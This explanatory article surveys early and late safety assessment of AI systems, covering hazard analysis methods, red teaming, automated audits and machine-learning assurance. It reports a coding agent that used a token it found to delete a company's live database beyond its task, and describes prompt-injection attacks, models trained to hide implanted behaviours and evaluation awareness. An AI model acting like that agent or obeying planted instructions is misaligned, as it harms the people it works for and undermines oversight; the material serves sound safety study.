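# Early and late assessments in AI development: finding hazards, shaping the design and validating performance in use

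## What early and late assessments are for

Developers of an AI system assess it many times between the first design and everyday use. In early assessments, they look for hazards and weaknesses while the design is still easy to change. In late assessments, they or outsiders determine whether the finished system is safe and useful enough for a particular setting. Evidence that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for the other.

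A simple example is an emergency brake that stops a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian and the driver has not reacted. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Swedish researchers and engineering firms built for a driving simulator. Radar picks up an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a person, while a second program rejects images unlike those in the training data. If the network detects a person and the second program accepts the image, the car brakes at full force. Before the main development work began, the team held a hazard workshop and identified two dangers: the brake might miss a pedestrian, or it might stop the car for no reason ("ghost braking"). The team had no finished brake to test at that point, but they now knew which dangers to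 design against.

SMIRK was only run in a simulator, but similar brakes are common on new cars, and their crash records are available. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Researcher Jessica Cicchino used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare identical cars with and without the brake, and found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among those that had it. In a subset of about 650 crashes with more detailed records, the reduction was 32% in daylight. There was no difference at night on unlit roads. A design workshop could not have produced these figures, but the crash records do not show which part of the brake fails in the dark.

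### The basic terms

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines harm as physical injury, or damage to health, property or the environment (*harm*, 2013). This includes a pedestrian's broken leg and the whiplash of a driver whose car stops suddenly on an empty road. Researchers on generative AI use the word more broadly. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) also counts false beliefs and unfair portrayals of social groups as harms.

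Electropedia's *hazard* (2013) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. For a designed system, this usually means a condition that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, a brake that fails to recognise people can lead to an injury on a busy road but not on an empty one.

Electropedia's *risk* (2013) defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe of their two hazards, but also as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as somewhat less severe but almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it, so the missed pedestrian is not obviously the larger risk.

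A safety requirement is a testable statement of what the system or one of its parts must do to keep a hazard's risk acceptable. For missed pedestrians, the SMIRK team set a maximum miss rate of 7% within 50 metres. For ghost braking, they allowed false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. At ten images a second, that limit would permit a false detection every hundred seconds if the network ran continuously. That rate is tolerable only because the requirement applies after the radar has found an object on a collision course. The team also required that in 99% of five-image sequences (half a second of video), the network miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

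Verification means checking that something meets its stated requirements, as NASA also describes it. An example is running SMIRK's network on images not used in its training and comparing its misses with the 7% limit. Validation concerns the need behind the requirements. The software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished the two in 1984 with questions that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the right product?" for validation, and "am I building the product right?" for verification. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) specify that validating a product requires representative operators in a representative environment. Engineers can also validate the requirements, long before a product exists, by checking that they express what the customer needs.

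SMIRK's operating context, the conditions in which it is meant to work, is limited to clear daytime weather on rural roads with no other traffic, so the brake could meet every requirement and still not help someone walking home at night. Commercial brakes showed a similar gap between test results and use on the road. Nearly half of the 2021 systems that IIHS tested earned its top rating in daylight track tests, but the road study of 2017–2020 models found no benefit on dark roads.

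An assurance case brings such results together in a structured argument that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. It has a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence that supports the argument. For SMIRK, the claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component is safe enough for its daytime rural setting. The argument links the two hazards to the requirements that control them, and those requirements to the tests that show the component meets them. The evidence includes the hazard analysis, records of the training data and the test results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists the scope of the argument as a separate component. Scope matters because a case applies only in its stated context, so SMIRK's case doesn't cover driving after sunset. The paper also assumes that a system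 is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. A statement that the developer used the best available tests does not meet that standard, because it describes the testing process without saying whether the system is safe.

### The two kinds compared

People carry out an exploratory assessment to discover hazards or weaknesses and inform the design, without fixing a pass mark in advance. A later-stage assessment examines a near-final or final system to support a decision about its use. The table gives the typical form of each.

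| | Exploratory assessment | Later-stage assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What could go wrong, and what should the designers change? | Is this system safe and effective enough for this use? |
| Object tested | Plans, requirements, single components, or snapshots (saved versions of an unfinished model) | The whole system, ideally in a frozen configuration: the exact version that will go into use |
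| Freedom to change the method | Wide. Assessors follow up surprises and invent new tests as they go | Narrow. Assessors settle the tests and pass marks first, because a pass mark chosen after the results proves little |
| Realism | Often low: workshops, simulators, stored images | Higher: real users, roads and weather, or close imitations |
| Cost of acting on the result | Usually small: a rewritten requirement, more training data | Often large: delay, redesign, recall |
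| Decision served | What to build, fix or test next | Whether to release, buy, license, restrict or withdraw the system |

### Where the distinction comes from

Several fields arrived at versions of this distinction separately. In education, the philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the terms formative and summative evaluation in a 1967 essay on judging school curricula. Formative evaluation helps course developers improve a course while they are still writing it, and summative evaluation helps a school decide whether to adopt the finished course. Scriven treated these as roles that an evaluation can play, so the same classroom test might be formative during drafting and summative once the course is finished.

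The statistician John Tukey distinguished exploratory from confirmatory data analysis, most fully in a 1977 book on the exploratory kind. He compared exploration to detective work and confirmation to a trial. The two should be kept apart because making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst compares crash rates in twenty independent subgroups where the brake makes no difference, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A striking subgroup is a good reason to collect new data, but the data that suggested the pattern cannot also confirm it in the usual way.

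The distinction between developmental and operational testing comes from military procurement. In developmental tests, engineers work under controlled conditions to find faults in a weapon or vehicle and check it against its specification. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange.

Scriven's distinction depends on the decision that follows, Tukey's on what the data can support, and the military's on the users and surroundings. These distinctions often coincide, which is why "early" and "late" work as shorthand. But they don't always coincide, as when engineers look for faults in a finished car on a test track.

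Weidinger and colleagues similarly divide AI evaluation into exploratory and directed types. Exploratory evaluation includes open-ended probing of a system. In directed evaluation, the evaluator selects a target, such as a risk of harm, decides what to observe as a sign of it and measures that. Exploration often supplies the questions for directed tests.

### Influence and information

Waiting for more realistic late evidence has a drawback, known as Collingridge's dilemma after David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology. Weidinger and colleagues apply the dilemma to AI, arguing that early evaluation has more power to shape a system, while later evaluation yields more accurate and complete information. They add a rule of thumb from safety engineering that the cost of fixing a hazard tends to grow exponentially over a system's life.

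Adding night driving to the emergency brake's requirements is easy at the design stage, although meeting that requirement may be expensive. Once the cars are on the road, change is slow. IIHS published its finding about dark roads in February 2022 and began work on a night-time rating. The next month it petitioned the US government for a requirement, according to its *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, later finalised a rule making pedestrian braking standard on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The rule dates from May 2024 and covers darkness as well as daylight, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The deadline is more than seven years after IIHS published its finding.

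Late information also has limits. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, puts the reduction in injury crashes at only 8.5%, compared with the 30% IIHS had found. The studies are not directly comparable, because PARTS counted cyclists and other people outside cars as well as pedestrians, and covered a wider span of model years. PARTS also could not tell whether automatic braking was switched on at the time of the crash. Even an accurate measure of failure may not show how to fix it. When IIHS tested eight small SUVs in the dark, no single sensor technology stood out, and good headlights did not reliably help. The one radar-only car performed about as well at night as by day, but it had been the worst of the eight in daylight.

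Weidinger and colleagues accept that software softens the dilemma, because developers can update it after release, at some cost. They propose evaluating repeatedly, from planning through to monitoring in use. Evaluation of a large generative model can start with the training data or a small, raw version of the model. They also want the tests that support a release decision to be kept from the people who build the system.

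### Three layers of evaluation

Besides timing, assessments can be sorted by what the evaluator studies. Weidinger and colleagues describe three layers, each taking in more context than the last. At the capability layer, evaluators examine the AI system and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and filters. At the human interaction layer, they study the people who use the system and what happens to them. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. With misinformation, for instance, an evaluator could measure how often a model produces false statements, then whether readers believe them, then whether trust in public information declines.

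Work at every layer can begin early. Weidinger and colleagues grant that the layers roughly follow a product's path from basic capabilities to wide use, but they reject reading them as a timetable with capability tests first and studies of society last. Before a system exists, researchers can study the psychology of persuasion or the economic effects of comparable technologies. A carmaker could likewise use a driving simulator to find out whether drivers pay less attention when they expect the car to stop itself, before anyone has trained the brake's network. Capability tests remain useful after release, for example when an update changes the model.

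### Why "evaluation" means different things

People who evaluate AI come from different disciplines and often use the same words for different work. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and sorts them into six paradigms, or families of work with similar goals, methods and assumptions. A few papers belong to more than one paradigm.

Benchmarking is the largest group, with 57% of the sample. Benchmarkers give many systems the same standard tasks and compare the scores. Work on real-world impact is the smallest group, with 3.2%, and often consists of trials that measure how much an AI system helps people with a task.

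Two other groups mainly want to understand how systems behave. Construct-oriented researchers (12%) use methods from psychology to infer an underlying ability, such as mathematical skill, from a pattern of answers. The group that Burden and colleagues call "exploratory" (14%) designs tasks to test a hypothesis about how a model processes information. In safety work, exploratory assessment instead aims to discover hazards.

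The remaining two concern assurance. "Evals" (10%) are mostly safety tests of general-purpose models, and often involve red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation; 7.9%) draws on formal software verification and aims to guarantee or bound behaviour, typically in systems such as self-driving cars. The percentages are a rough guide, since the sample was selective and Burden and colleagues warn that it may over-represent benchmarking.

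These differences cause practical confusion. An AI developer may use "capability evaluation" to mean a test of whether a model is too dangerous to release, while a company thinking of buying the model may mean a test of whether it can do a clerk's job. Burden and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act similarly uses "evaluation" for both measuring capabilities and identifying risks. Readers also can't infer from a method's name what its results can support. Red-teaming is valuable early on because it finds concrete faults that developers can fix, but a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the system is safe.

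### Assessments that do both jobs

Early and late are the ends of a range, and one method can serve both purposes. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports tests that did both. AAA, the American motoring association, drove four production cars towards a pedestrian dummy on a closed course. When it repeated its night-time procedure from 2019, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, up from none in 2019. AAA also dressed the dummy in the reflective clothing that road workers wear. At night some cars did better with the clothing, while detection failed completely in others. Although the cars were finished products and the procedure was largely fixed, the clothing tests exposed a weakness that designers can work on.

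ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, allows for this kind of discovery. As Borg and colleagues summarise it, verification covers dangerous scenarios developers already know about, while validation includes a search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, the developers go back and modify the system.

Data from everyday use can also support exploration. PARTS first used its crash records to estimate how well the brakes work. For *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), it searched largely the same records for conditions in which equipped cars turn up unusually often. Among 7,447 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars, equipped cars turned up unusually often when the person outside the car was aged 15 to 19. This association does not show that the brakes work less well for teenagers, and PARTS recommends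 further study of how these crashes happen.

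## Identifying hazards

PARTS could search crash records for unexpected patterns because the cars were already on the road. Before release, the two main ways to identify hazards are to analyse the intended system on paper and to probe a trained model for unexpected behaviour. Paper analysis can start before any software exists, and it can cover people and procedures as well as machines. Probing needs a working model, but it can reveal behaviour that no design document describes. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this is because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it learns.

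Developers can usually start with published taxonomies of AI risks and databases of past incidents. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) caution in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a taxonomy can look more complete than it is. They add that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so the databases may be skewed towards events that attracted attention rather than the most likely or severe ones.

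### Working through parts and deviations

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of a system's parts. For each part, analysts record how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effects would follow and which measures already guard against it. They record this in a table, and engineers can rank its entries and work through them. For SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, one entry might describe how mud on the camera lens hides a pedestrian, so the car doesn't brake.

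FMEA suits hardware, whose parts break at rates that engineers can measure. Khlaaf argues that it suits software much less well, because software failures come from design flaws rather than random breakdowns. FMEA also tends to miss hazards that arise while every part is working. For example, SMIRK's network may detect a pedestrian in a carnival costume while the program that screens out unfamiliar images correctly rejects the picture, so the car fails to brake.

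A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what a process should do. For each stage, a team combines parameters, such as flow or temperature, with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to identify possible deviations. It then lists each deviation with its causes, consequences and existing safeguards. In SMIRK, for example, "no" braking force leads to the car hitting a pedestrian, and "less" braking force leads to it stopping too late.

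HAZOP needs a clear account of normal operation. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against using HAZOP when they analysed an AI coding agent, because the method assumes well-defined stages and makes little allowance for an adversary. Its guide words "more" and "less" are also hard to interpret for a chatbot's answer to an arbitrary question.

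### Analysing control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to avoid and treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out the method in four steps:

1. Define the losses and the hazards that can lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions.
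2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify the circumstances in which each command, or its absence, would create a hazard.
4. Work out what could cause those unsafe commands, or cause a safe command to go wrong.

A controller in this sense may be a person, a team or a program. It acts on a "process model", which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. In an example from lecture slides by Thomas (2024), a spacecraft's computer disables the thruster in mid-air because its process model wrongly shows that the craft has landed. An analyst who looked only for broken parts could overlook this hazard, since the computer may be doing what its programmers specified.

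### A worked example: an agent with access to a database

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds. Some rental firms could not find records for people arriving to collect cars. According to The Indian Express's *'No warning, no confirmation'*, the incident began when the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task.

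The agent found an access token, a string that works like a password, on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data. Railway's interface for programs accepted the valid token and deleted the volume immediately, whereas its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway later recovered all the data.

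Suppose a similar company wants to analyse such an agent before giving it access. To find the losses, its analysts can borrow a step from Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*: list the people with a stake in the system, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. Here the company values its records, rental firms value uninterrupted service, and drivers value their privacy. The losses are therefore:

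- L1: The company permanently loses customer records.
- L2: Rental firms cannot serve their customers.
- L3: Drivers' private details reach people who should not have them.

The hazards are states of the system that can produce these losses:

- H1: Live records are missing or wrong (L1, L2).
- H2: No intact, recent backup is available (L1, L2).
- H3: Customer records are in a place that unauthorised people can read (L3).

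The control structure has four levels. An engineer gives the agent tasks and access. The agent sends commands to the cloud provider's interface, and the interface carries them out on the database. As feedback, the interface returns results and error messages to the agent, which reports to the engineer. The engineer can also consult the provider's dashboard. Drawing this structure already exposes the weakness that the engineer learns about a deletion only after it has happened.

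Analysts then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows these for the agent's command to delete data.

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when needed | A test copy with real customer records stays online after the test | H3 |
| The agent gives it when it should not | The agent deletes the volume that holds live bookings | H1 |
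| The agent gives it too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the old database before anyone has checked that the new copy is complete | H1 |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | A clean-up of expired bookings runs past the cut-off date and removes current ones | H1 |

Next come the causes. Carlucci and colleagues describe a version of this step in which analysts consider four situations. For the database they might find the following:

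- The controller has correct feedback and still acts unsafely. The agent has read that the volume is live, but it selects deletion as a step towards fixing a login error.
- The controller has wrong or missing feedback. The interface identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and the agent treats it as a test copy.
- The controller gives the right command, but nothing carries it out properly. The engineer cancels the agent's token, but the provider's servers go on accepting it for several minutes.
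- The right command arrives, but the process does not respond as expected. Staff order a restore, but no backup appears because deleting the volume also removed the backups from view.

Something close to the last of these happened in the PocketOS incident, where Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. The engineer's commands need the same treatment as the agent's. The token used in the incident gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

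The final product is a set of constraints. Turning the hazards around gives the general ones: live records must stay complete and correct, an intact backup must always be available, and only authorised people may read customer records. The causes lead to more specific rules:

- The agent's token works only in the test environment.
- The provider holds every deletion for a fixed period, during which staff can reverse it.
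- Deleting a volume leaves its backups intact and visible.
- A person approves any deletion of live data through a channel that the agent cannot use.
- Test copies that contain customer records expire automatically.

Railway (2026) has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours. One of its file-deletion commands also does not run when an AI agent calls it, according to Railway's documentation.

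All of these rules operate outside the language model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, argued for this after the incident, writing that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" (a system prompt is a standing instruction to the model). Doshi and colleagues likewise want separate software to check every tool call before it runs. The software would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones and ask a person about the rest. Asking about every action would weaken the human check, because people who see constant requests start approving them out of habit.

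The constraints leave gaps. A 48-hour undo is little help if the agent alters prices slightly and nobody notices for a week, so the analysts need to repeat the exercise for the command to change data. The example was also written with hindsight, so it shows how the steps work but not that a team using STPA in March 2026 would have foreseen what happened in April.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

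*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. The first warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The second sets insulin doses without waiting for a person's approval. The third is a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each case, the paper presents three control diagrams covering different parts of the system's development and use.

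The losses identified extended well beyond physical injury to include wasted time, damaged reputations, and less privacy or creative diversity. Some unsafe actions were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others were poor design choices, such as training a sepsis model on clinical measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Such a model might score well in tests but give doctors little new warning. Communication also failed, often because feedback between teams was missing, as when developers train a model on data that another group collected earlier.

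To draw the diagrams, the researchers also had to establish who controls whom. The software controls part of doctors' work if the hospital obliges them to act on the sepsis alert, but it only informs them if they may ignore it. These two arrangements need different safeguards, even though the model is the same.

Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA needed only a few adaptations for AI, and they turned their version into a guideline called PHASE. They say it covers the whole system, includes social harms, links each harm to someone who can prevent it, and lets analysts track new hazards as the system changes. Their evidence is mostly their own experience with the three cases, plus a trial in which four graduate students used the draft guideline. They did not compare STPA with another method on the same systems, so the study does not establish that STPA finds more hazards. They also acknowledge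 that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, that the work takes time and expertise, and that none of the cases involved an agent.

Later studies do cover agents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a research agent inside an AI company and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The paper also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. Fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot suggests that modest effort with STPA can be worthwhile, though the judgement about prevented incidents was again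 made in hindsight.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent at an imaginary but typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. In one unsafe action they analysed, the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has produced harmful output. This may happen because approval takes too long or because the warning sits in a queue. In the arrangement they modelled, a suspicious session reaches a human reviewer about 30 minutes after it ends, whereas the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

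Carlucci and colleagues also used a companion method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for controls that work as designed but gradually weaken, a kind of hazard that STPA tends to miss. For instance, reviewers may read an agent's explanation before its code and then check the code against that explanation. A company may also install a new model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. They had no operating data to confirm that either happens in practice, and they expect other analysts working from the same documents to produce different lists of hazards.

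Doshi and colleagues used the analysis to derive enforceable rules for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a user's medical appointment and reveals the nature of the appointment in an email to colleagues. One resulting rule forbids the agent to email anyone information that is private from that person. In a simplified formal model of the system, an automated search found leaks without the rule and none with it. The search covered only sequences of limited length, and the researchers had not yet built the rule into a working agent.

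Analysts are also starting to use language models for hazard analysis, which creates new hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* used one to propose causes, and warns that this can skew which causes analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool that uses a language model. The hazards include the tool emailing its report while errors remain unresolved, and a doctored system description steering the analysis.

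### Probing a trained model

An expert red team for the database agent might include a database administrator, a security specialist and someone who has worked at a rental desk. The team needs a copy of the system with invented records, so that a successful attack does no damage. The unsafe actions from an STPA, past incidents and the experts' own suspicions are good starting points.

Suppose the security specialist hides an instruction in a customer's comment, telling the agent to send all bookings to an outside address. Doshi and colleagues describe a similar case on the code-sharing site GitHub, where planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish them. If the agent resists, the specialist can reword the instruction or split it across several comments. If it complies, the team looks for the simplest version of the instruction that the agent still follows.

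AI developers usually use "red teaming" to mean a search for harmful outputs. Khlaaf objects to this use of the term and considers the practice closer to stress testing. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. The difference matters to a company that buys an agent, because a red team may have attacked the model thoroughly without checking whether the company's staff would notice an attack.

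In automated behavioural audits, another language model does much of this work. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, an auditing tool that Fronsdal and colleagues introduced in 2025. A researcher specifies a suspected behaviour, such as the agent concealing its mistakes. An auditor model then invents a scenario, plays the user over many turns and simulates the replies of any tools that the agent calls. Usually a further model scores the transcripts so that people can concentrate on the worst. Gupta and colleagues built Bloom, also in 2025, to examine a particular behaviour in more depth. Anthropic used auditing agents when testing Claude Opus 4 before release.

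An audit may find nothing because the auditor is weak rather than because the model is safe. According to *ANCHOR*, existing auditor models often refuse to play a malicious user, or play one so ineffectively that the target seems safer than it is. Researchers can measure this weakness by hiding known problems in models and counting how many an auditor finds. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 language models for this purpose, each with a hidden behaviour that researchers implanted and then trained the model not to disclose.

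An automated investigator did best on these models with tools that use other language models to generate varied prompts and that need only the inputs and outputs of the model under investigation. Tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but less. Some tools that did well on their own failed to improve the investigator's results. Behaviours that models learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations. An auditor's success on one kind of model therefore does not reliably predict its success on another, and problems that arise naturally in training may differ from those trained into these models.

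The team has to confirm a failure, whoever finds it. Suppose an audit transcript shows the agent deleting bookings and then reporting that all is well. A person should first read the whole transcript, because the scoring model may have misjudged it. The simulated tools may also have misled the agent, for instance by labelling the bookings as duplicates. The team then repeats the scenario several times on the same snapshot, since a model's output can vary between runs. It changes names and wording to see which details affect the result, and removes signs that the scenario is artificial, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently (evaluation awareness). A final run against real database software, still with invented records, can show whether the commands would have worked.

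An agent's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent produced a written "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. A language model can generate a plausible but inaccurate account of its actions, so investigators should rely on the record of commands. They should enter each confirmed failure in the hazard log with the exact version and settings that produced it.

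### Why a discovered failure does not give a failure rate

A confirmed failure proves that the system can fail in that way, but not how often it will, because the testers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The failure rate in everyday use depends on how often each kind of situation arises and how likely the system is to fail when it does. Multiplying these two quantities for each kind of situation and adding the results gives the overall rate. Red teaming can help estimate the chance of failure in a given situation, but the team's choices, rather than everyday use, determine how often each situation appears in the tests.

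Suppose a red team runs 1,000 sessions with the database agent. In 500 of them, the agent meets a login error while a powerful token is within reach, and in 100 of those it deletes live data. The failure rate is 10% across all sessions and 20% in the dangerous situation. The red team would report the same 10% however often that situation arises in real use, but the expected rate of deletions in use depends on that frequency. If the situation arises in one real session in 100,000, the expected rate is 0.2 × 0.00001, or two deletions per million sessions. If it arises in one session in 100, the rate is 2,000 per million.

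Malicious users also search for failures, and a weakness that almost never appears by accident can become common once someone publishes instructions for exploiting it. If a failure could cause a severe loss, knowing that it is possible may be reason enough to act, especially if the remedy is as simple as delaying deletion.

### When to stop looking

An STPA team can end its paper analysis once it has checked every command in the control structure for the four ways a command can be unsafe and traced the causes of each unsafe one. The analysis covers only what the diagram shows, so it will still miss a forgotten backup service or an undocumented token.

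Probing has no such end, but statistics can help if the sessions resemble real use. The mathematician I. J. Good published a suitable estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If testers have run N sessions and seen n₁ types of failure exactly once, then:

chance that the next session shows a new type ≈ n₁ / N

The reasoning is simple if each session shows at most one type of failure. If any one of the N sessions had come last, it would have revealed something new only when its type of failure appeared in none of the others, meaning that testers saw that type exactly once. The share of such sessions is n₁ / N.

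With 14 such types in 2,000 sessions, the estimate is 14 / 2,000, or 0.7%. Testers who continued would at first expect to find a new type about once every 143 sessions. If the company released the agent at this point and it handled 10,000 sessions a day, about 70 of them would show a type of failure that testing had not found. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm those failures could do, which the formula does not measure, since it counts a misspelt street name and a lost database equally.

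The estimate also depends on how testers sort failures into types. Treating every deleted table as a separate type gives a higher n₁ than grouping all deletions together. Testers cannot count failures that nobody notices. When developers change the model or its tools, the old sessions may not represent the new system.

The most important condition is that testers draw sessions at random from the kind of use the system will get, for example by replaying a random sample of user conversations. Red teaming breaks this condition because experts choose unusual situations and each session influences the next. A team that keeps refining one successful attack will see the same few types repeatedly, which lowers n₁ and makes the search look nearly finished. Switching to a new technique may suddenly reveal many types that earlier sessions gave no hint of.

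Red teams therefore need other ways to decide when to stop. They can check that they have tried every unsafe action from the paper analysis, and that teams with different skills have stopped finding new types of fault. They can also search for deliberately implanted faults, as in *AuditBench*, since a team that misses half of these has probably missed real ones too. None of these checks gives the probability that faults remain, so teams should search longer when the possible losses are more severe.

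### The problem of incomplete lists

A more basic objection to any list of hazards for a general-purpose model is that the model's uses are so varied. People can use the same model to write a poem, advise a patient or run a database, and they will connect it to tools that its developers have never seen. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many harms emerge only after other companies have built the model into their products. On this view, a finished list mainly reflects which hazards the analysts could think of.

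Khlaaf accepts that nobody can assess a general model for every conceivable task, and concludes that assessors should examine each use separately. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no standard assessment for vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes that developers define the operating context, including the application, the users and the data, and then look for hazards within it. For instance, an image classifier trained on too few examples of darker skin becomes a specific hazard when doctors use it to look for skin cancer, because it may miss tumours in some patients.

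Limiting how an agent is used also lets developers control losses without predicting every behaviour. The database company does not need to know every reason an agent might delete its bookings. A bad guess, a planted instruction and a faulty update can all produce the same command, and an undo period guards against all three. Doshi and colleagues similarly argue for giving agents narrow tasks, because developers can state precise safety requirements for an agent that reschedules meetings but not for a general-purpose assistant.

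This answer works only if something enforces the limits. PocketOS had given its agent a routine coding task, but a token on the same machine gave the agent access to the live database. The answer is also weaker when the harm comes from words. A company can stop an agent from deleting records, but it cannot undo the effect of bad medical advice once a patient has acted on it. Analysts may also leave out losses that matter to people they did not consult. Doshi and colleagues accept that in some high-stakes settings the right decision may be not to use an agent.

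## Testing components and unfinished models

Limiting a system to a narrow task also makes its parts easier to test. Developers can test a single component, such as a trained image classifier, before the rest of the system exists. A general-purpose language model isn't limited to a narrow task, so its developers test snapshots saved during training for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. In both cases, developers are testing something different from what people will eventually use.

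### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for showing that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its place in a larger system. They wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. Developers work through six stages, returning to an earlier one when a test fails:

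1. Scoping. Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole system and decide what the component must contribute. They allow for other safeguards, such as a doctor who checks the output, and for people's tendency to trust automated advice too readily.
2. Requirements. The team turns each duty into something measurable. "Identify pedestrians near the crossing" might become a limit on how far the box that the model draws around a person may exceed the person's outline. Some requirements cover robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training examples.
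3. Data. The team specifies and collects data that are relevant to the operating context, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Training. Developers train several candidate models, test them and choose the one with the best balance of strengths. They keep a log of their decisions.
5. Verification. People independent of the developers check the chosen model against every requirement. They test it on new data, and may also prove mathematically that its output stays within set bounds for a range of inputs.
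6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the system and test the two together in realistic scenarios. They also plan how the system will notice and respond when the model makes an error or an assumption stops being true.

The data stage can be demanding even for a simple task. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. This gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Few data sets would contain them all, so the team has to find the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. Imbalance in the data can be just as serious. One model for predicting acute kidney failure was trained on data of which 93.6% came from men, so its reported accuracy might not hold for women.

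AMLAS separates the data into three sets. Developers use one to build the model and another for their own tests, but they never see the third, the verification data. If they saw an image the model got wrong, they could add it to the training data, and the model might then get that image right without improving on similar ones. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, including rare combinations such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

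AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and assumes they are correct. If the original hazard analysis missed a danger, a team could complete all six stages without noticing it.

### SMIRK's requirements and data

Borg and colleagues believe they were the first outside York to apply all of AMLAS. They used it on the pedestrian-recognition component of SMIRK, their simulated emergency brake. Besides the limits on missed pedestrians and false detections, they required the component to identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and to locate each one to within 50 centimetres. It also had to process ten images a second and work for pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright pose.

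The team adapted these figures from earlier research. The 93%, for instance, is an illustrative number in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that the targets suited SMIRK, but did not derive them from an acceptable rate of injury. Meeting them is therefore evidence that SMIRK detects well, but it doesn't establish the level of risk.

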